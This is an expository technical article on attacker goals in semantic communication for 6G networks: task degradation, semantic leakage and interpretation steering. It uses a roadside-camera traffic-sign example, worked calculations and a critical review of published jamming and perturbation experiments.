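# Task Degradation, Semantic Leakage and Interpretation Steering: Three Goals of Attackers in Semantic Communication

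## How semantic communication works and where an attacker can reach it

In semantic communication, a learned model extracts the information a receiver needs for a task, and the link carries that information instead of reproducing every bit of the source. Much of the research is preparation for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The main attraction of semantic communication is that it needs less radio bandwidth, because the link carries only what the task requires.

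For example, a roadside camera might photograph a traffic sign beyond a bend and report it to an approaching vehicle. An ordinary link would send the vehicle a compressed photograph, whereas a semantic link sends a latent code, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the photograph. A second network in the vehicle turns the list back into a sign. The vehicle brakes if the decoded sign is a stop sign, and no person looks at the picture at any stage.

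In 1949 Warren Weaver, explaining Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication to general readers, distinguished three problems: transmitting symbols accurately, conveying the intended meaning, and affecting what the receiver does. Shannon's theory dealt with the first and deliberately left meaning out. *Towards Native AI in 6G Standardization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces semantic communication back to this scheme and names its levels syntactic, semantic and pragmatic. For the camera, the syntactic level concerns whether the right numbers arrived, the semantic level whether they still stand for a stop sign, and the pragmatic level whether the vehicle stops.

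### The path of a message

The source *x* in this example is the camera image. The semantic encoder *f*, a neural network at the roadside, computes the latent code *z* = *f*(*x*). The radio channel adds noise *n*, so the vehicle receives *z* + *n*. A real channel also has fading and interference, which this notation leaves out. The semantic decoder *g* turns the received code into an output *g*(*z* + *n*), which is either a reconstructed image or the class of the sign. The downstream task is whatever the vehicle does with that output, such as classifying the image or choosing to brake.

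Engineers usually train *f* and *g* together. They feed in example images, simulate the channel between the two networks, and adjust the parameters of both to lower an average loss. If the loss is distortion, usually the mean squared error between *x* and *g*(*z* + *n*), the pair learns to restore pictures. If the loss counts mistakes in the task, the pair learns to preserve whatever separates one sign from another and may discard the rest, including details that a human would use to notice that something was wrong. Training assigns no fixed meaning to any single number in *z*, and a code means "stop" only because the decoder trained with this encoder produces a stop sign from it.

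A conventional link compresses the photograph and protects it against errors in separate steps. A source coder such as JPEG first removes redundancy without regard to the channel. A channel coder then adds controlled redundancy so that the receiver can correct a limited number of wrong bits, and a checksum shows whether the correction worked. When the noise is too strong, the checksum fails, the receiver discards the packet and requests it again, and the operator sees bit errors and lost packets. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in such links as "explicit and observable". A learned decoder has no built-in check of this kind. It returns some output for any input of the right shape, and from a damaged code it may return a crisp picture of the wrong sign. The paper notes that meaning can fail in this way while packet delivery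 and bit error rates stay within acceptable bounds.

This contrast is only about the link. A vehicle that received a perfect photograph would still need a neural network to classify it, and an attacker can fool that network even when every bit arrives intact. Semantic communication also puts learned components inside the link, on both sides of the radio. A passed checksum then shows at most that a code arrived as sent, and no longer confirms that the vehicle has the camera's picture.

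### Analogue codes, tokens and shared knowledge

Two early designs, DeepJSCC and DeepSC, set the pattern for semantic communication. Deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC), developed for images, replaces the source coder and the channel coder with one encoder network, whose output values are transmitted directly. DeepSC applies the same end-to-end training to text and aims to preserve a sentence's meaning even if the wording changes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues cite the two as demonstrations that learned encoders and decoders can recover meaning over badly impaired channels. DeepJSCC also degrades gradually, so a little more noise gives a slightly worse picture, whereas a conventional link works almost perfectly up to some noise level and then collapses. Gradual degradation is an advantage under ordinary noise, but it also removes the sudden failure that would have alerted an operator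 to a problem.

DeepJSCC in its original form is analogue, sending the continuous values of its latent code to the channel more or less directly. Standard encryption and authentication, however, operate on exact strings of bits. An authentication tag, a short value computed from the message and a secret key, matches only if every bit is right. An analogue code never arrives exactly as sent, so an exact check would reject every legitimate message. Designers of analogue semantic links therefore need encryption and authentication schemes that tolerate noise.

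Digital semantic systems go back to sending bits. *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into two groups by how they turn continuous features into discrete symbols. With probabilistic modulation, a network outputs a probability for each possible symbol and the sender draws from that distribution. With deterministic modulation, a quantiser rounds the features by a fixed rule. One such rule, vector quantisation, uses a codebook, a numbered list of vectors that the sender and receiver both hold. The sender finds the entry nearest to its own vector and transmits only that entry's number, which takes ten bits if the codebook has 1,024 entries. Systems that send tokens, the numbered units on which language models operate, also transmit entries from a finite list. The resulting bits can travel in ordinary packets, with the usual retransmission, encryption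 and authentication.

The discrete step has its own weakness. Chen and colleagues point out that pushing the encoder's output slightly across the boundary between two codebook entries changes the transmitted number, and that a few wrong bits in this number can select an entry with a very different meaning. A sound cryptographic authentication tag lets the receiver detect bits flipped in transit, but it doesn't reveal that an image pushed the encoder's output across a boundary beforehand, because the sender encrypts and signs the wrong number just as it would the right one.

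Both analogue and digital systems may also use a shared knowledge base, meaning models, facts or context that both ends use to fill in what the sender leaves out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list a text system that matches each message against the shared base and transmits only the remainder. Other designs reduce sentences to triplets of a knowledge graph (two things and the relation between them), and some recent ones use large language models to rebuild rich output from compact cues. The less the sender transmits, the more of the final message comes from the base. If the camera and the vehicle hold different editions of a codebook, entry 417 could mean "stop" at one end and "give way" at the other, even with no transmission error. The two ends would have to verify that they hold the same base, because authenticating the message would not reveal the mismatch.

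### Points of attack

An attacker has three points of access along the message's path from the road to the brake, and two more during the system's preparation.

| Where | In the traffic-sign example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scene or input | Alters the sign, or the image before the encoder processes it | Access to the roadside or to the camera |
| Radio channel | Listens, or transmits a signal that adds to the camera's | A radio within range |
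| Latent code in transit | Reads, changes, replays or drops codes at a relay or base station | A position on the network path and, if the link uses cryptography, a way around it |
| Training data | Adds doctored examples to the data behind *f* and *g* | Influence over a data source or a participant in training |
| Shared knowledge | Changes the codebook, facts or model at one end or both | Write access to the store or to its updates |

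Attackers also differ in their goals. They may want to make the vehicle's task fail, learn something private from the code, or make the vehicle decode a sign they chose. An attacker's position partly limits which of these goals they can achieve. Someone who only listens cannot change what the vehicle decodes, however much they know about its networks.

The last two rows of the table differ from the others in timing. Poisoned training data corrupts the model before the link carries any real messages, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues warn that the effect may stay dormant until deployment, when few remedies remain. The risk continues after the first training run because many designs keep learning in the field or combine updates from many devices. In digital systems, attackers can also target information outside the latent code. According to Chen and colleagues, packet sizes, timing, task identifiers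 and codebook version tags can reveal intent or context to an observer who never decodes the message, and an attacker who tampers with version negotiation can leave the two ends using different versions.

Attackers also differ, independently of their position, in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and parameters of *f* and *g*. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, for instance by showing the camera various signs and watching how the vehicle reacts. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and observes some internal signals, such as latent codes sent over the air. White-box access may be an unrealistic assumption for a closed military link, but it seems more plausible for a public network. Cameras and vehicles from different makers must understand each other's codes, which requires shared or at least compatible models, and a model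 that ships in every new car is hard to keep secret. An attacker without white-box access can build a substitute network and develop the attack on that, because a perturbation computed on one network often works on another trained for the same task. Zhang, Liang and colleagues list this transferability and repeated queries among the reasons many effective attacks need no access to parameters.

The best-known tool for attacking a trained network is the gradient-based perturbation. Let *F* be the whole chain from image to sign class, and let ℓ be a loss that measures how wrong the class is. In training, engineers compute the gradient of ℓ with respect to the parameters, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly, and then move the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and instead computes the gradient with respect to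 the input, then moves every input value slightly so that the loss rises. In a targeted attack, the changes instead lower the loss for one chosen wrong class. Each change is tiny, but their effects add up. Suppose a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values and the loss has a slope of 0.01 in each. Changing every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction raises the loss by about 0.31. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by about 0.006. These numbers are invented and the estimate is first-order, but the factor of roughly 55 between the two results explains how a network that tolerates random noise can fail under a computed perturbation of equal strength.

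Any claim about such an attack depends on which changes the attacker can make. Zhang, Liang and colleagues give the standard definition of worst-case loss for an input *x* with correct answer *y*, which is the largest value of ℓ(*F*(*x* + δ), *y*) over every perturbation δ in an admissible set *S*(*x*). For an image file, *S*(*x*) might contain all changes below some size per pixel. The set is different on a radio link, because the perturbation is sent over the air, and bandwidth, modulation and coding restrict what reaches the decoder. An experiment that adds δ directly to a stored latent code therefore assumes an attacker with finer control than a roadside transmitter would have.

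### The state of the technology in 2026

As of 2026, semantic communication exists mostly in research prototypes and simulations. 3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations that writes the specifications for mobile networks, will largely determine its role in them. Its requirements group, SA1, has completed a study of 6G use cases, TR 22.870, which was approved in March 2026 (3GPP, 2026). Such a study collects use cases and potential requirements but does not specify an encoder or a code.

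3GPP's *Study on 6G Use Cases and Service Requirements* (2025), a draft from June of that year, lists 39 use cases under AI, none with "semantic communication" in its title. *Semantic Radio Access Networks* (2025) counts one of them as a semantic communication use case, the last on the list, which covers "AI-driven multi-vehicle cooperative perception" and was accepted at SA1's meeting in Fukuoka. Three more proposals followed in November 2025, when the group met in Dallas with the study 77 percent complete, according to 3GPP's *Agenda for SA1#112* (2025). 3GPP's *Agenda Drafting AI* (2025) lists one on an "AI Agent enabled Semantic Communication Service", another on joint source-channel optimisation and a third on token communication. It records comments and revisions for them but no decisions, so it is unclear whether they were accepted.

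The accepted case closely resembles the roadside camera. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe it, a vehicle asks the network about an area beyond its own sensors, and the base station authenticates the request and selects other vehicles to help. These vehicles send AI-encoded features, which the system fuses and decodes into a map of the surroundings. Authenticating the request establishes who is asking, but not whether the features describe the road correctly.

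Industry may well begin with channel state information, a device's reports to the base station on how the radio channel is distorting its signals. Zhang, Xu and colleagues summarise company presentations from a 3GPP workshop in March 2025 in which ZTE, Lenovo and Qualcomm all apply joint source-channel coding to these reports. A panel described in the Next G Alliance's *Technology Roadmap Working Group* also puts this application first on its roadmap, followed by repetitive machine-to-machine traffic, the category a traffic sign would belong to.

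None of this is close to a finished standard. *Agent in 6G* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026) dates the start of work on 6G service requirements, the step after the study, to the second quarter of 2026. In *Highlights* (2025), 3GPP assigns the first 6G specifications to Release 21 and expects the final freeze of their interfaces no earlier than March 2029. In 2021, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, began a technical report on semantic communication for connected devices and smart cities, which it still listed as a draft in March 2026 (ITU, 2026).

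## The three objectives defined and told apart

Zhang, Liang and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker can pursue after reaching a point on the message's path. Task degradation means causing wrong inferences, misclassifications or failed decisions at the receiver. Semantic leakage means extracting sensitive information from latent codes or shared knowledge. Interpretation steering means leading the receiver toward a meaning the attacker chose, without altering the message's syntactic structure.

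The survey states this division in a few lines and gives no formal definitions. Its formula for worst-case loss fits degradation, but it has no counterpart for leakage or steering. Both papers it cites for steering deal with shared knowledge, so it is unclear how the survey would classify an attacker who rewrites a code in transit. Such loose terms are acceptable in a survey, but an experimenter needs precise definitions because they determine what to measure. For example, a "stop" sign that arrives as "clear" seems to fit both degradation and steering. Two neighbouring fields supply most of what the definitions need. Adversarial machine learning covers degradation and steering, and quantitative information flow, which measures how much an observer learns about a secret, covers leakage.

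### Task degradation

A degradation attacker tries to make the receiver's average task loss as large as a limited budget allows:

maximise E[ℓ(*F*(*x* + δ), *y*)] subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ *B*

As before, *F* is the whole chain from source to task output, *y* is the correct answer and δ is the perturbation. E is the average over messages and channel noise, and *B* is the most power the attacker can use. An attacker on the radio channel adds δ to the signal instead of the source, but the objective stays the same. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, also solve the reverse problem of finding the weakest perturbation that causes an error. An experimenter can therefore report either the damage at a fixed power or the power needed to cause a fixed amount of damage.

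What counts as degradation depends on the loss ℓ. Zhang, Liang and colleagues use "task" broadly enough to include restoring the source. With distortion as the loss, a blurred picture is therefore a degradation even if the vehicle still recognises the sign. If the loss counts only wrong signs, the same blur adds nothing to it. Engineers can also weight errors by their consequences, so that reading "stop" as "slow" has a loss of 1 and reading it as "clear" has a loss of 10. An attacker who maximises this weighted loss will make the vehicle read "clear" whenever the budget allows it, and an observer can't tell this attacker from one who wanted "clear" from the start.

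### Semantic leakage

Let *A* be a private attribute, such as whether a particular person appears in the camera's picture, and let *O* be whatever the attacker observes. *O* may be a latent code, but it may also be an answer from the shared knowledge base, since Zhang, Liang and colleagues point out that someone who can query it may infer facts that no one ever transmitted. Leakage is the improvement in the attacker's best guess:

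*L* = Σₒ Pr(*o*) · maxₐ Pr(*a* | *o*) − maxₐ Pr(*a*)

The last term is the chance of guessing right without the observation, where the best strategy is to name the most common value. The sum is the chance of guessing right with the observation, averaged over everything the attacker might see. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) gives both this difference and a second version that uses the ratio of the two chances. If the attribute has two equally likely values and the code lets the attacker guess it with 90 percent accuracy, the difference is 0.4 and the ratio is 1.8.

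Many engineers would instead use mutual information, which is the average drop in uncertainty, in bits. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty. If the attacker's guess is right 90 percent of the time whichever answer is true, about 0.47 bits remain, so the code has leaked about 0.53 bits.

The two measures can disagree widely. Suppose the secret is which of 256 equally likely people sent a message. One system always reveals one bit of the sender's identity. Another reveals nothing in seven messages out of eight and the full identity in the eighth. Both leak exactly one bit on average, but the attacker names the right person 0.8 percent of the time under the first system and 12.8 percent under the second. Cases like this are why *Low-Complexity Dynamic Directional Modulation* (2023), a study of leakage from wireless transmissions, warns that mutual information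 may be an inadequate measure. Averages also hide the worst case, which in the second system is a message that fully identifies its sender. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) therefore separates the leakage from one particular output from the expected and maximum values over all outputs.

The success rate of guessing can mislead in the opposite direction when the attribute is rare. For example, suppose one in ten wearers of a medical monitor has a certain illness, and the monitor's codes let an eavesdropper pick out a fifth of the wearers, of whom 40 percent are ill, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. "Not ill" is still the best guess for every wearer, so the success rate stays at 90 percent and *L* is zero. Yet an insurer would pay for that list, and the mutual information is about 0.14 bits. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020)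 handles such cases with a gain function, which assigns a value to each combination of guess and true answer. If a correct "ill" is worth 9, a correct "not ill" is worth 1 and a wrong guess is worth nothing, the codes raise the eavesdropper's expected gain from 0.9 to 1.5. A gain function can also reward near misses, which suits secrets like a location.

These numbers mean little until someone decides which attributes are private, because the code has to reveal the sign itself to be useful. The guess made without the code must also take into account everything else the attacker knows, and Chen and colleagues warn that side information makes an intercepted code more revealing. The definition assumes a perfect guesser, so training a network to guess the attribute gives only a lower limit on the leakage, apart from sampling error. If the network fails, the code may still be unsafe.

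### Interpretation steering

A steering attacker fixes a meaning *t* in advance and looks for a code *z*′ that the receiver will decode as *t*:

minimise E[ℓ(*g*(*z*′), *t*)] subject to *z*′ ∈ *V*

Here *g* is the decoder, with any task network behind it, and *V* is the set of messages that pass the system's checks. In *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, Xi and Zhu (2025) describe nearly the same aim for an attacker on the network path, who wants the decoded output to approximate a chosen target while the code stays statistically similar to legitimate ones. An attacker who can alter the shared knowledge base can change *g* instead, so that an unmodified *z* decodes to *t*.

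Steering resembles the targeted attacks that Sagduyu and colleagues test on a simulated semantic link. The researchers limit the power of the perturbation but do not separately check form, so a targeted attack is steering only if its result would also pass inspection. One of their two averages counts, for each original label, only the target label that the attack reaches most often. It therefore measures the success of an attacker who will accept whichever wrong meaning is easiest to produce, and an attacker who needs a specific meaning, such as "clear", may do much worse.

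### What "without altering the syntax" can mean

In Weaver's scheme, the syntactic level concerns whether the right symbols arrived. By that standard, rewriting a code in transit alters the syntax, so an attacker could steer interpretation only before the encoder or through training and shared knowledge. This strict reading would fit the two papers that Zhang, Liang and colleagues cite, but it would exclude the attacks of Xi and Zhu, whose purpose is to replace the code in transit. In practice, researchers use a weaker standard, which they define in at least three different ways.

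The weakest is that the packets are valid. Their format is right, error-detecting checks pass and the ordinary error statistics look normal. A more demanding condition is that the latent code has normal statistics, so that a monitor comparing it with past codes finds nothing unusual. A third condition concerns the output, which should be a fluent sentence or a natural-looking picture. Strictly speaking this is no longer a matter of the message's form at all, but it decides whether a person who looks at the result becomes suspicious. The conditions come apart easily:

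| What reaches the vehicle | Valid packet? | Normal code statistics? | Natural output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code far outside the usual range, with a newly computed checksum | Yes | No | Possibly, since a decoder may turn odd codes into crisp pictures |
| A genuine code with its values shuffled, with a newly computed checksum | Yes | Yes, if the monitor looks only at overall mean and spread | Probably not |
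| Yesterday's code for a clear road, sent again today | Yes for a checksum, no for a check on freshness | Yes | Yes |
| The camera's own code for a doctored sign | Yes | Often | Often |

These invented cases show why a claim that an attack "preserves syntax" means little unless the author names the check. A checksum is much weaker than an authentication tag because anybody can compute one for a new message. The set *V* in the definition of steering should therefore contain the codes that pass the checks a particular system performs. If the receiver performs none, every code is in *V*, and steering is the same as a targeted attack without a stealth requirement.

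### A worked example with three signs

Suppose the latent code has two values, *z*₁ and *z*₂. The vehicle scores three possible readings of the code, using *z*₁ for "stop", *z*₂ for "slow" and −*z*₁ for "clear", and acts on the one with the highest score. The camera sends the code (0.6, 0.4), so "stop" scores 0.6, "slow" 0.4 and "clear" −0.6, and the vehicle stops.

A degradation attacker succeeds with any wrong reading, and the score for "slow" is only 0.2 below that of the correct reading. The smallest change that closes this gap lowers *z*₁ and raises *z*₂ by 0.1 each, a change of length √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The two scores are then equal at (0.5, 0.5), and any further change in the same direction, however small, makes the vehicle read "slow".

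An attacker who wants "clear" needs a longer push. Lowering *z*₁ to zero brings "clear" level with "stop", but at (0, 0.4) "slow" ranks above both. For "clear" to rank first, *z*₁ and the sum *z*₁ + *z*₂ must both fall to zero or below. The nearest point that meets both conditions is (0, 0), at a distance of √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.72, which makes the push about five times as long. Since transmitted power grows with the square of the length, the push takes 0.52 units of power instead of 0.02, or 26 times as much.

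The factor of 26 comes from the choice of target, and an attacker who wanted "slow" would need no more effort than the degradation attacker. Under the same constraints, an untargeted attack never takes more effort than a targeted one, and often takes far less, because the attacker can choose whichever wrong answer is easiest to produce. Sagduyu and colleagues likewise describe the untargeted attack as the easier of the two.

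If the attacker who wants "clear" has only enough power for a push of 0.5, using all of it to lower *z*₁ moves the code to (0.1, 0.4), which the vehicle reads as "slow". The attack degrades the task but fails to steer the interpretation to "clear". An investigator who sees only the wrong reading can't tell whether the attacker intended degradation or steering.

A check on the code makes the difference larger. Suppose the vehicle rejects any code whose length differs from the original's 0.72, because all genuine codes have about that length. The code (0, 0) has length zero and would fail. The smallest push that produces an acceptable code for "clear" then ends near (−0.51, 0.51). That push is about 1.12 long and takes 62 times the power of the original degradation attack. The same check hardly affects the degradation attacker, whose push grows from 0.141 to 0.142. The geometry of a real decoder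 may make the attack easier than in this toy example, but the example shows that a validity check can seriously hinder one objective while barely affecting another.

Random noise rarely steers the meaning to a chosen target, even in this small example. A push of length 0.15 in a random direction turns "stop" into "slow" about one time in nine, and a push of length 0.73 produces "clear" about one time in ninety. The chance is even smaller in real codes, which have hundreds or thousands of values. When Xi and Zhu decoded codes with injected noise, the pictures were blurred and distorted but did not become pictures of something else.

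### Cases on the boundary

An attacker who deliberately makes the receiver interpret "stop" as "clear" achieves both task degradation and interpretation steering, because the task loss rises and the receiver gets the meaning the attacker chose. The definitions describe what an attacker optimises, and one act can serve two objectives. For a classifier with one correct answer per message, every successful steering toward a false label is also an error. Researchers who report only the error rate will correctly count such an attack as degradation but miss that the attacker chose the errors.

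Blurring the picture is degradation only. It raises the distortion, and perhaps the number of misread signs, but no one has chosen a meaning for the receiver to adopt. Ordinary jamming is usually degradation only as well.

Steering can also happen without any measured degradation. Suppose the camera reports a label together with an urgency, and an attacker changes "obstacle, brake now" to "obstacle, routine". The label is still right, so if the engineers test only labels, accuracy stays at 100 percent while the vehicle brakes too late. A proper loss would include urgency, but in some choices every option is correct. If a vehicle asks for a free parking space and two are free, an attacker who ensures that the reply always gives the one outside a particular shop causes no error in any single message. The pattern becomes visible only over many messages. Steering is therefore not a special case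 of degradation, although the two overlap wherever the task metric covers what the attacker changes.

Attackers often eavesdrop before they steer. In one of Xi and Zhu's two attacks, the attacker intercepts the code and decodes it into an approximate image, using the same decoder as the receiver, before changing anything. By the definition above, this step leaks any private attributes the image shows, even if the attacker has no interest in them. A proper description of the attack should list both leakage and steering, which is the final objective. Because the attacker has to read the code first, encrypting it can hinder this kind of steering as well as the leakage, but encryption would do nothing against someone who alters the scene in front of the camera.

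The hardest case to classify is one with no attacker. A camera and a vehicle may start to interpret messages differently because one of them received a model update first, or because winter made the roads look unlike the training pictures. Zhang, Liang and colleagues observe that such harmless drift in shared context can resemble a deliberate attempt to desynchronize the two ends. The definitions above don't help much here, because they depend on an attacker's objective and the operator sees only the outcome. Even a consistent error doesn't prove steering, since a mismatched codebook can also turn "stop" into "give way" every time. An error that consistently benefits someone is a reason to investigate, but proof would have to come from elsewhere, such as the update logs.

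### Comparison with confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has long sorted threats by whether they violate confidentiality (outsiders learn what they should not), integrity (someone changes what should stay unchanged) or availability (users can't get the service when they need it). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts this scheme to learned systems. It defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of timely and reliable access to a system. An integrity violation forces the system to perform poorly on its intended objectives and produce predictions that align with the adversary's objectives. A privacy compromise leaks restricted or proprietary information, including details of training data, weights or architecture.

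Leakage corresponds most closely to the last of these. Vassilev and colleagues explain that machine-learning researchers tend to prefer "privacy" over "confidentiality" as the general term because "privacy" also covers what a model's legitimate outputs reveal about its training data. The distinction matters on a semantic link. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading a code, but the vehicle entitled to decode the sign may also be able to work out who was standing next to it. That counts as a leak under the guessing measure, even though it breaks no confidentiality rule in the usual sense.

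Steering and much of degradation fall under integrity. NIST's definition covers both poor performance and outputs that suit the attacker, so it doesn't separate the two objectives. Some degradation belongs under availability instead, because Vassilev and colleagues class poisoning that makes a model generally unreliable as an availability attack. In cryptography, "integrity" has the narrower meaning that data stays as the sender produced it. A doctored road sign violates integrity only in NIST's sense, because the sender's data isn't altered afterward.

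The older scheme handles access and time better. Chen and colleagues list jamming, flooding and attempts to exhaust the receiver's computing power among the threats to semantic links, and NIST's taxonomy includes attacks that make a network run slowly or use more energy. A "stop" that arrives correctly but two seconds late clearly belongs under availability. The degradation formula doesn't measure time, so it would count that message as a success unless the engineers add delay to the loss. Model theft also fits NIST's scheme better than it fits a definition of leakage based on latent codes and shared knowledge. Neither scheme deals well with authenticity, meaning who sent a message, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate concern.

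Other surveys do not sort threats by objective. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) follows the stages of a system's life cycle, which is convenient for an engineer responsible for one stage. Zhang, Liang and colleagues relate their threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but organise the detailed threats by where and how an attacker exploits learned behaviour. Chen and colleagues mix categories based on what an attacker does (leakage and manipulation) with categories based on where it happens (the knowledge base and the model).

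The threefold division is useful because it separates errors the attacker chose from random ones. Suppose two attackers each corrupt one sign in a hundred, one producing a random wrong sign each time and the other always turning "stop" into "clear". Both violate integrity and leave the vehicle with 99 percent accuracy, but they need different amounts of power, as the three-sign example showed, and leave different evidence. The vehicle also behaves differently, because random errors will sometimes make it brake unnecessarily, whereas the chosen error always sends it across the junction.

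## How attackers degrade the receiver's task

In 2022, Sagduyu and colleagues attacked a complete semantic link, from the picture at the sender to the decision at the receiver, and measured how often the receiver was wrong. They had in mind a surveillance camera that reports intruders to a security centre, but their simulation used simpler pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey-scale pixels. The receiver had to name the digit.

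### An early experiment on handwritten digits

The system consists of three neural networks. An encoder turns the 784 pixels into 40 numbers and sends each number in a separate transmission, called a channel use. A decoder rebuilds the picture from the 40 noisy numbers, and a classifier identifies the digit in the rebuilt picture. The researchers trained the encoder and decoder to reduce the picture's mean squared error, with a penalty whenever the classifier's loss rose above its level on clean pictures. A classifier trained only on clean pictures does poorly on rebuilt ones, so they alternated over several rounds between retraining the encoder and decoder and retraining the classifier on the decoder's latest output. The simulated channel added only Gaussian noise. During the attacks, the signal-to-noise ratio was 5 decibels (dB), so the signal had about three times the power of the noise.

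The attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the sign of the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each value. For the attack at the camera, the researchers traced the gradient back through all three networks to the pixels and changed the picture before the encoder processed it. For the attack over the air, they traced it back only to the decoder's input and added the perturbation to the received signal, as a second transmitter would. A third attack combined the two, with a weak perturbation of strength 0.1 at the camera.

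At a strength of 0.3, the camera attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.11, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The over-the-air attack also cut accuracy sharply, even when its power was low compared with the receiver's own noise. Jamming with Gaussian noise did little until its power far exceeded the receiver's noise. Combining the camera and over-the-air attacks did the most damage. The weak change at the camera survived transmission and reduced the radio power the attacker needed to push accuracy below a given level.

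Targeted attacks also worked, though less often on average than untargeted ones. Sagduyu and colleagues report an average over the easiest target for each original digit, and another over the easiest original digit to turn into each target. The second average probably overstates an attacker's chances too, since an attacker at a particular junction can't choose which sign stands there.

### Whether the picture survived

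Sagduyu and colleagues' best-known claim from the experiment is that the attack destroyed the meaning while the reconstruction stayed good. They base it on the mean squared error, which was 0.09 when accuracy fell to 0.11, a value they describe as small. The error was 0.019 without an attack, at the same noise level and with the same 40 channel uses, so the attack raised it almost fivefold. Making the noise ten times stronger, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 dB to 0 dB, had raised the error only from 0.016 to 0.026.

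On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a receiver that ignored the signal and always showed a uniform grey of average brightness would have a mean squared error of about 0.31², or 0.095. By the paper's own measure, the rebuilt pictures were hardly closer to the correct ones than this blank grey square. A blurred average of all the training digits would do better than the grey square.

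The figure of 0.09 may simply reflect the size of the perturbation. Changing every pixel by 0.3 produces a mean squared error of 0.3², or 0.09, unless some pixels reach black or white and can't change by the full amount. The doctored picture may therefore have had an error of about 0.09 before it entered the encoder. The paper does not specify whether the researchers compared the output with the original picture or the doctored one. If they used the original, the output was about as far from it as the grey square was. If they used the doctored one, a receiver that removed the perturbation perfectly and showed a clean digit would also have scored about 0.09. In either case, the figure does not show that the picture survived.

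It doesn't show the opposite either. A readable digit covered in speckles and an empty grey square can have the same mean squared error, and a person can usually still read an MNIST digit after a change of 0.3 per pixel. Sagduyu and colleagues write only that the rebuilt images "may look similar" to the originals. Asking people to name the rebuilt digits, or running a separately trained classifier on them, could have settled the question.

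The camera attacks produced nearly the same reconstruction error although their success rates differed, so this error is a poor measure of how badly the task has failed. A receiver in operation could not use it at all, because computing the error requires the original picture, which the receiver lacks.

### Semantic jamming compared with random noise

In semantic jamming, the attacker shapes interference to distort the features the learned decoder relies on, whereas an ordinary jammer tries to drown out the signal. The interference stays within the power and bandwidth limits of a real transmitter. Zhang, Liang and colleagues warn that a decoder that is robust to random noise may not be robust to this interference, because the interference can push the received signal into regions that were rare in training.

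A small push in the right direction can cause far more errors than much stronger random noise. Suppose a latent code has 400 values and the channel adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each, so the noise has a total length of about √400, or 20. Suppose also that training on this noise has left every code 4 units from the nearest boundary between two meanings. Only the part of the noise that points toward the boundary matters, and that part has a standard deviation of 1, so noise alone carries the code across in about one in 30,000 messages, an error rate that would satisfy an engineer. But an attacker who knows the direction can bring the code to the boundary with a push of only 4 units, and ordinary noise then carries about half of the messages across. The push has a power of 4², or 16, which is 4 percent of the noise's power of 400.

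Training with stronger noise would help, but inefficiently. To withstand an attacker as powerful as the noise, the codes would have to lie more than 20 units from the boundary. That would take training noise five times as large in every value, with 25 times the power, and a link built for that much noise could carry far less information. The attacker's advantage is smaller for shorter codes. With 40 values, as in the digit experiment, the push of 4 units would take 40 percent of the noise's power. These numbers are invented and real boundaries are curved, but the example shows why training on random noise may not protect against a disturbance chosen by an attacker.

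### What a jammer has to know

The over-the-air attack on the digits requires the attacker to know the decoder, the classifier and the current transmission, because the gradient depends on the signal being attacked. The perturbation must also reach the receiver in sync with that transmission. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROME*, consider this impractical in real time.

The radio channel also makes the attack harder in a way that a simulation with noise alone leaves out. A radio wave changes phase as it travels, and a phase shift of θ leaves only the fraction cos θ of a push pointing in the intended direction. At 60 degrees half of the push remains, at 90 degrees none does, and at 180 degrees it moves the code away from the boundary. At 5.9 GHz, a frequency used for vehicle communication, the wavelength is about 5 centimetres, so a change of 2.5 centimetres in the path from the jammer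 reverses the push. A car driving toward the jammer at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in about two milliseconds.

An attacker who does not know the message can compute a single perturbation that harms most messages, but the receiver can estimate this fixed pattern and subtract it. Later attackers therefore trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a fresh perturbation each time. Zhou and colleagues improve on this by giving the generator its power limit in advance, so that one network works at many power levels. Their attacker still knows everything about the target model and knows the statistics of both radio channels, but not the channels' state at any moment or the signal in transit. The generator trains on many simulated signals and channels, so it learns perturbations that work across random phase shifts. The researchers' equations still add the jamming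 to the signal symbol by symbol, without any timing error.

In simulation, this jamming reduced an undefended ten-class classifier to 10.00 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, at a jamming-to-signal power ratio of −7 dB. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, Gaussian jamming had hardly any effect. An attack that used the exact signal in transit did even more damage than the generator, so not knowing the message makes the jamming measurably less effective.

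These perturbations may not be "imperceptible", as they are usually described. If both figures are ratios of average power, a perturbation at −7 dB has a fifth of the signal's power. The system was trained at a signal-to-noise ratio of 13 dB, where the noise has a twentieth of the signal's power, so the perturbation is four times as strong as the noise under those conditions. A receiver that tracks its total interference could detect the increase, even if nothing in the signal showed that an attacker had shaped it.

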